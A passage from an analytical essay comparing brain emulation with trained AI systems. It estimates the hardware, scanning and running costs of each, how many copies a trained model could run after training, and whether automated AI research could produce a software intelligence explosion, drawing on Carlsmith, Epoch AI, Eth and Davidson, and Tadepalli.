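| Groups of neurons (2008) | 2 million | 50,000 |
| Spiking neurons (2008) | 2,000, or 200 with the corrected figure | 300 |
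| Five compartments per neuron, event-driven, with learning (2026 memo) | 3,400 | 700 |
| Electrophysiology (2008) | 0.2 | 250 |
| Metabolism (2008) | 0.0002 | 2 |

The number of emulations that the world's AI chips could run depends on how much detail an emulation needs. If five compartments per neuron are enough, there is already hardware for hundreds of emulations. If an emulation needs the full electrophysiology of the 2008 table, all the AI chips in the world could run only one, at about a fifth of human speed. These estimates don't account for better software, which might make some of the more detailed models feasible.

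The memo's figure of 2,000 emulations for the end of 2026 is a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents divided by 20,000 chips per emulation. The forecast comes from *AI 2027* and has turned out to be quite accurate. Its figure for the end of 2025 was 18 million H100-equivalents, which is between Epoch AI's figures for chips running and chips sold. If sales kept growing at the same rate after mid-2026, about 50 million would have been sold by the end of that year, and about 40 million would be running if installation takes three months.

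The estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation is less reliable than the figure of 40 million chips. If the emulations kept all their synapses, 40 million chips could run about 900 of them, not 2,000. At the memo's most optimistic figure of 10,000 chips per emulation, they could run 4,000.

Counting in H100-equivalents adds some error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, and a brain simulation can't use most of that arithmetic. But newer chips also tend to have more memory. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year that peak arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. The stock of chips can therefore probably hold somewhat more emulations than the table suggests. Epoch AI's sales estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is small compared with the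 uncertainty about the brain.

No single project could use all these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used them for nothing else, they would run about 40 emulations without deletion, or 87 at the memo's central figure. One percent of the world's chips would run between 7 and 16 emulations.

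Adding more hardware to run emulations would mean competing with AI companies for high-bandwidth memory. An emulation needs thousands of terabytes of it, and Li and Bye (2026) report in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce.

### Scanning the brain

An emulation also needs a scan that shows every synapse. The established method is to cut the brain into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the best machines would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. (The memo wrongly describes this projection as a completed scan.) A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so scanning it the same way would take roughly 190,000 machine-years. The memo puts the cost at around $100 billion.

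Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells until the tissue is many times its original size, and can then see synapses with an ordinary light microscope. They can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. The best current version is slower than electron microscopy, but it uses standard equipment. The memo estimates that a human scan using faster microscopes, which already exist for other work, would take 16,000 machine-years and cost about $4 billion. No one has yet combined expansion with these faster microscopes at the necessary resolution.

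Software then does most of the work of tracing neurons through the images, but people still correct its mistakes. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first map of *C. elegans* to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to follow. AI is quickly getting better at tracing, so its cost will probably fall faster than that of any other part of scanning.

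### Learning rules

Programmers also need equations for how the neurons behave. The equations are well established for the first few milliseconds after a signal arrives. Longer periods are harder to model, because over hours and days synapses change in strength, new ones form and old ones disappear. These changes depend on proteins, genes, hormones and sleep.

An emulation without the rules for how a brain changes with experience might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn anything. It would forget each result straight away, so it would be little use for speeding up research. Slightly wrong rules might be worse than none. Common drugs change people's mood and memory through small changes to the brain's chemistry, so small errors could gradually turn an emulation into a different or mentally ill person.

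Researchers can't easily measure the rules for each type of neuron. To see a synapse in full detail, they have to preserve and slice the tissue, so they can look at it only once. They could instead grow many neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and examine each one at a different time. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed, and according to the memo, nobody has tried to work out the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

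Recordings from living brains can't yet supply the missing data. Zanichelli and colleagues found no method that has captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### What is likely to come last

The learning rules now look most likely to be the last ingredient to arrive. Scanning is also far from ready, but it mostly requires building and paying for enough microscopes, while the learning rules require discoveries. Computers are already good enough for the level of detail in the 2025 models. In Sandberg's 2014 simulation, by contrast, hardware most often arrived last.

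Hardware could still be the last requirement to be met if emulations need much more detail. Running Sandberg and Bostrom's metabolic model would take about 5,000 times the combined computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026. If that total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would take about nine years to grow that much. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

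Maximilian Schons, a lead author on the 2025 report, suggests in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a convincing mouse emulation could be built in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both depend on researchers first succeeding with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. Schons adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years.

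Advanced AI might bring the date forward, but it couldn't skip the laboratory work. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, preparing brain tissue takes weeks, and a careful team would test the method on at least one mouse before destroying a human brain. The memo estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and probably more than a year.

If Schons's date is right, the first human emulation would arrive about when falling chip prices bring its running cost down to $200 an hour. It could then compete with skilled workers almost immediately, running on whatever hardware the AI industry had built by then.

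## What it costs to run a designed system, and how many copies can start at once

A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head uses a great many neurons for minutes. A computer does it in one operation. An emulation of that person would have to simulate all the neurons, whereas a designed system only has to produce the right answer.

Treating a computer chip the way an emulation treats a brain suggests how large the difference could be. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) uses the example of Nvidia's V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ a second. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Similarly, when programmers simulated an old microprocessor,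 the 6502, transistor by transistor, the simulated chip ran at a thousandth of its original speed, even though their computer's clock was about a thousand times faster than the original's.

The saving for a brain could be much smaller, because neurons work differently from transistors. Carlsmith expects some saving because evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have. It had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit it into a skull and run it on very little energy, and it could never start again. But the chemistry inside a cell may easily do some things that would take a digital computer a lot of arithmetic.

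### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. It grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then one of the organization's technical advisers. Carlsmith set out to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better engineer might manage with fewer.

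| Method | Starting point | Estimate in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Programs that do the retina's work | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | Programs that recognize images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy use | At most about 10²¹ |
| Communication | Traffic between brain cells | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

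Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second. In the simplest model, each spike a synapse receives adds one number to the receiving neuron's total. Allowing 100 operations for each would cover more complicated synapses and several theories of how they learn, and would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires adds a roughly equal amount, from 100 FLOP/s per neuron for units like those in an artificial neural network to a million for a one-compartment version of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

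The low figures assume event-driven simulation. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second instead would take at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The branches of a neuron might also do more computation than simple models include. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

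Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because a smaller network might do as well and because predicting a system's behaviour can be harder than doing its job. For example, it takes a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane couldn't do the supercomputer's work. The range may also be too high, because many neurons seem to carry the same information, perhaps to protect against noise. In one study, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varied in only about ten independent ways, so a program might replace the whole group with a few numbers.

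The functional method takes the computation a program needs to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, two of the retina's jobs, takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina has other jobs too, and recent neural networks that predict its actual signals need far more computation. Scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though Carlsmith suspects that these networks are larger than they need to be.

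For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with a program that can label ten photographs a second using 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumes that labelling photographs occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex and that doing it fully as well as a human would take 100 times the computing. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith says that both assumed numbers are made up, and doubts that the 1 percent figure has a definite meaning. The visual cortex also predicts movement and responds to what the animal's own body is doing, so there may be no meaningful answer to how much of it an image classifier replaces.

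The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so an ideal computer with the same power could do about 10²¹ of them a second. This is an upper limit on the operations needed to imitate the brain only if they don't outnumber the bits the brain erases. In principle, a machine can calculate while erasing almost nothing, but several of the physicists and other experts Carlsmith consulted doubted that the brain does this, since a single spike uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

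The communication figure comes from AI Impacts (2015), which estimated that the brain sends between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ messages a second from cell to cell. It then assumed that the brain does as much arithmetic per message as a small sample of computers did. Neither AI Impacts nor Carlsmith investigated whether that was likely.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the task, and puts the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, not neuroscience, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

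An H100 can nominally do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The 2026 memo on emulation estimates that an emulated brain would need 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s after every saving, and 20,000 chips because of its memory requirements. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a well-designed system would need hundreds of times less arithmetic than an emulation. It might still need several chips, because memory and connections could slow the arithmetic, and Carlsmith assumes they never do.

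### The surplus that training creates

Nobody knows how to write a program that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and does what a brain does. Language model developers get their software by training it, which takes far more computation than running the finished model.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The adjustable numbers inside a model are its parameters, and those it uses for a given token are its active parameters. With invented but plausible figures, the surplus works out as follows:

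1. A model has 10¹² active parameters and trains on 5 × 10¹³ tokens.
2. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
3. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
4. The finished model needs only the two operations for prediction. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
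5. Dividing the cluster's speed by that of one copy gives about 350,000 copies.

The size of the model cancels out of this calculation:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × writing speed of one copy)

A model ten times as large would need a cluster ten times as fast to train it, but each copy would also need ten times as much computing power to run, so the number of copies would stay the same. That number depends on how fast the cluster reads tokens during training, which is 5.8 million a second. Writing a token takes a third as much computation as reading one in training, so after training the cluster can write about 17 million a second, enough for 350,000 copies writing about 50 a second each.

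A developer with only enough hardware to run one copy would need about 95,000 years to train the model. So even if hardware limits when human-level AI arrives, a project that has spent all the money it could raise on training can run a great many copies.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is the speed the chips actually reach in training. They usually run slower when generating text, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips have to fetch its parameters from memory for each token. Operators reduce this waste by running many copies at once, so that one fetch serves all of them. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) assume in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that chips running models reach 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed. If the cluster in the example reached 40 percent of its peak in training but only 10 percent when generating text, it could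 run just under 90,000 copies.

Memory also limits how many copies can run at once. At 40 percent of peak speed, the training run would take about 87,000 H100s, which together have 7,000 terabytes of fast memory. Copies on the same group of chips can share one set of parameters, but each copy needs its own record of what it has read and written so far. Divided among 350,000 copies, the memory would be 20 gigabytes per copy, before setting aside space for the parameters. If a copy working through long documents needed 100 gigabytes, the cluster could hold at most 70,000 copies.

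Long reasoning reduces how much each copy gets done. A copy that writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer produces five answer tokens a second instead of 50.

Developers could also divert chips that were not used in the training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 44 percent of which were running models.

### Published estimates

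Denain and colleagues asked how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks its models could already do. They estimated that GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At that rate, the 480,000 H100-equivalents running models could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT usage figures implied about 20 trillion, and their median estimate was 19 trillion.

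They converted tokens to workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so the second uses METR's tests, in which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. The table applies both conversions to OpenAI and to the invented cluster, which could generate 1.5 trillion tokens a day. The last row instead divides the computing power by Carlsmith's central figure.

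| What counts as one worker | OpenAI in 2025 | The example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 6.3 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 35,000 |

From the first two rows, Denain and colleagues arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. (They describe the brain-based figure as 500 times smaller, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. The published summary speaks of "tens of millions" of workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version.)

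The brain-based count is so low because GPT-5 used much less computing than a brain seems to. It needed only about 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write at the speed of human thought, hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain. This is probably both because many office tasks require far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and because GPT-5 did much less than a brain does.

01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses a simpler conversion and estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, about as many as Denain and colleagues gave for OpenAI alone. Its estimate is lower partly because it allows each worker 57.6 million tokens a month, about twelve times as many as a person's thoughts would fill. One of its three methods also starts from the $90 billion a year that customers were paying for AI, so that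 method measures how much work people were buying rather than how much the hardware could do.

In *Compute as People*, the newsletter writer caseymilkweed estimates that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, again only on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could do about 2.9 million eight-hour workdays of labour each day. That is within the range Denain and colleagues give, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both rely on tests of how models perform on software and research tasks.

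### One emulation or thousands of models

If hardware is the last obstacle to a trained system, the machines used to train it can run tens or hundreds of thousands of copies once it is finished. An emulation needs no comparable training run, so if hardware is the last obstacle, only one copy can run at first. Byrnes's undiscovered design would run its extra copies on chips bought for language models rather than on hardware needed for its own training.

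The cluster in the example could run about four emulations, at 20,000 chips each. The emulation memo assumes that a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 such models. If the models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each, the number falls to 200.

This probably understates the gap, because a group of 8 to 16 chips can serve many users at once. The chips for one emulation have a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 10 percent of that speed, they could run 20,000 copies of the model in the example, if they had enough memory.

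The price gap is even larger for some tasks. The memo estimates that a model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, making the emulation about a million times as expensive. With caseymilkweed's conversion and a rent of $2 per chip per hour, an hour of expert work by a model costs $1, so an hour of emulation costs 40,000 times as much.

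All of these figures compare systems with different abilities. A faithful emulation could do everything the original person could do at a desk, including work that no model can yet do. A designed system that could do the same might reason for much longer or use a much larger network than the example model. If it needed 100 times as much computing as that model, the chips for one emulation could still run 200 copies of it. Its advantage over emulation would disappear only if it needed about 20,000 times as much.

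### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Long reasoning could make the first human-level system expensive to run. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this cost lasts, because the developer pays for the extra reasoning every time somebody uses the model. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that the cost can be significant at first but doubts that it lasts, because the price of any given level of ability drops rapidly.

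How rapidly the price of running a model falls depends on the measure. Epoch AI looked at the price per token of the cheapest models that could match an earlier model's score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and for other tests and scores the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates these figures to between April 2023 and March 2025. The fastest falls came in the last year of that period, so they may not continue.

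*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions, because price per token can mislead if a newer model needs more tokens to reach the same score. For leading models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

Only part of the fall in inference prices lets more copies run on the same chips. Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or when competition forces companies to accept smaller profits. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices for openly licensed models fell more slowly and more evenly across quality levels. It suggests that cheap open models may have pushed down the prices of later proprietary ones. If so, part of the reported fall came from competition rather than better software.

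Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2026 growth rates of 4.6-fold a year for the capacity to run AI agents and 2.6-fold for computing. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier. Some of that gain came from newer chips, so an owner of old ones wouldn't have received all of it.

Genewein and colleagues' figure of a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is probably a better guide than falling prices to how many copies a fixed cluster could run later. The table applies that rate, and the top rate from *The Price of Progress*, to the 350,000 copies in the example.

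| Time after arrival | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 year | 1 million | 3.5 million |
| 2 years | 3 million | 35 million |
| 3 years | 9 million | 350 million |

The overhang when the system arrives may therefore be only a small part of what the existing hardware could eventually support. But developers often make versions that need less computing power by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which takes time and ties up some of the chips. They may also use the gains for a more capable system instead of more copies of the old one.

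Falling prices also matter if the first system costs more than a human. A trained system that cost 200 times as much as an office worker would match the worker's wage in about five years if its cost fell to a third each year, and in a little over two years if it fell to a tenth. An emulation that started at the same cost would take about 20 years if it depended on cheaper chips alone.

### Whether a copy is a worker

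The number of copies depends partly on how operators divide the available capacity. The example cluster could run 350,000 copies at 50 tokens a second or about 2 million at the speed of human thought. Copies work around the clock, so one running at 50 tokens a second writes as many tokens each day as 18 people think in a working day. The 350,000 copies therefore count as 6.3 million workers.

How much work the 18 people's worth of tokens can do depends on the task. On METR's one-hour software tasks, GPT-5 used 3 to 30 times as many tokens as a person would, assuming a person thinks at 30,000 tokens an hour. In translation, it used far fewer than a person would. Even where GPT-5 used more tokens, it was usually cheaper. Denain and colleagues estimate that an hour-long debugging task costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer.

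A larger problem is that most jobs combine tasks a model can do with tasks it can't. Suppose a model can instantly do 90 percent of an engineer's work. The engineer still has to do the other 10 percent, so output per engineer rises at most tenfold. A company with 1,000 engineers could get the output of at most 10,000, even if it ran a million copies of the model. Denain and colleagues therefore count workers only on the tasks that models can already do, and they point out that the models of 2025 couldn't have done some of the other tasks with any amount of computing.

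A human-level system would by definition remove this problem for work done at a computer, because its copies could take over whole jobs. The remaining uncertainty would be how much computing each job needs. Epoch AI suggests that millions of copies could learn from their work and share what they learned with all the others. Emulated workers would have no obvious way to do that, because nobody would know which synaptic changes to transfer from one emulation to another.

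Seven million workers would add less than 1 percent to the world's workforce, but they would be an enormous addition to AI research. Denain and colleagues put the total staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. If a company assigned just 1 percent of the 7 million to research, those 70,000 workers would outnumber those companies' entire human staff by seven to one.

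## Whether more copies make research go faster

An overhang would let a company put a very large number of artificial researchers to work at once, causing a one-time jump in the pace of research. Research would keep accelerating only if their discoveries enlarged or improved the research force enough to bring the next discoveries sooner. The pace could easily jump without continuing to accelerate. If the easy ideas ran out after a few months, research would slow down again, though the company would keep what it had found.

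### A thousand times more researchers

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. A common way to write this is

pace of research ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

where λ (lambda) is at most 1. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. At λ = 0.4, doubling the pace takes nearly six times as many researchers, a thousandfold increase gives about 16 times the pace, and a millionfold increase gives about 250 times.

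Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people hired for one year would get as far as 1,000 hired for ten. If λ is 0.4, the larger group would get as far in its year as the smaller one would in two and a half. At the same λ, research would go a little over twice as fast if 70,000 AI workers joined the 10,000 people at the leading AI companies.

The value of 0.4 is only an illustration. Copies of an AI system might waste less effort than people do, since they can share notes instantly, or more, since identical copies tend to have the same ideas. But even at sixteen times the pace, a year's progress would take only about three weeks.

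### When each doubling pays for the next

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out what would happen after the jump. They assume that AI can do all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Their simplest example starts with one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

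Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling of efficiency takes. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if the factor is below two, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers.

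Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power is then growing faster than recalcitrance. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four go like this:

| *r* | Length of the next four doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
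| 1 | 30 days each |
| 3 | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

The initial number of copies affects how long the first doubling takes, and *r* determines whether later doublings take more or less time. So a large overhang could bring a burst of progress even without an explosion. At *r* = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. For algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 percent a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7 percent, which gives an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in that figure. Most of their other estimates come from Epoch AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on language models.

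| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the margins of error are wide. For image recognition, for example, the range is about 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates also mostly concern training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs.

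Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power to experiment with every year and could pick up the easy improvements at each new scale, which researchers with fixed hardware couldn't do. The lower range includes both outcomes.

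Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Eth and Davidson are among their co-authors, so the calculation isn't an independent check.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Once every available chip is running the best experiment anyone can think of, more researchers may not help. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that need each other:

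*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, each set to 1 at the start. The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can stand in for the other. If ρ is below zero, the term with *L* shrinks towards nothing as labour grows, and the pace can't go above *K* × 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times the original pace, even with unlimited researchers. The formula gives the following speed-ups when computing stays fixed:

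| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 110 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that a software intelligence explosion might soon stall. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so Epoch AI looked at estimates from other industries. One study of American manufacturing implied a ρ of about −0.4 for labour and capital. Epoch AI said that a similar value for AI research would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

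Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that published estimates of ρ, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast artificial researchers might reorganize their work this way in days or weeks.

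He also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good point, but it is weaker if much of the measured improvement came from making models bigger, as work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

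Another reply is that the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. Eight AI researchers surveyed by Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. This reply matters less for an overhang than for later, more intelligent systems, because an overhang supplies more copies of the system a company already has.

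Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited computing power wouldn't slow progress much at first, but it could once research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He rejects lower values partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could achieve a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute in under a year without more hardware.

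Direct estimates of the bottleneck conflict. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reports two estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of how easily labour can replace computing in AI research. Labour and computing are good substitutes if all research computing counts, so limited computing puts no ceiling on how much extra researchers can speed up research. If only the number of experiments at the largest scale counts, labour can't replace computing at all, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

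The debate about fixed hardware leaves out that the spare chips in an overhang can run both researchers and experiments. At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times the labour makes progress 10 times faster, and ten times the experiments as well makes it 60 times faster. A company that finds Byrnes's missing algorithm while data centres are full of chips bought for language models could increase both. If a company has already committed its chips to research, each chip it moves from experiments to run another researcher lowers the limit on how fast progress can go.

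Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues say the longest runs take three months or more, and a new system can't help with research until its training ends. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

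Most of these models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A million copies of a system that can't do some part of the job would have the same problem.

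Tadepalli therefore treats AI progress as two separate things. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. If α is the share of tasks AI can do, then even with unlimited copies

maximum research effort = human effort × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, unlimited copies that could do half of the tasks would raise research effort about sixfold, and copies that could do 90 percent would raise it about 370-fold. If the pace of research grows as effort to the power 0.4, a 370-fold increase in effort makes progress about 11 times faster. (At σ = 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and copies that do 90 percent of the work raise output only tenfold, as in the earlier example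 of the engineers.)

A software intelligence explosion needs both of these ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

If only efficiency improves, the humans who do the remaining tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the artificial workforce doesn't grow, and the same amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks.

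Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Doubling the total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required factor of 2.

Nobody has a list of AI research tasks for counting how many of them AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. If task lengths are distributed as they are in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. That gives capability returns of 3.45. But the 60 percent depends on how common very long tasks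 are, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of runs above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both ratios were above 1, producing an explosion, in 49 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent only the efficiency ratio fell short, in 7 percent only the capability ratio did, and in 7 percent both did. Tadepalli says the 49 percent figure shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen.

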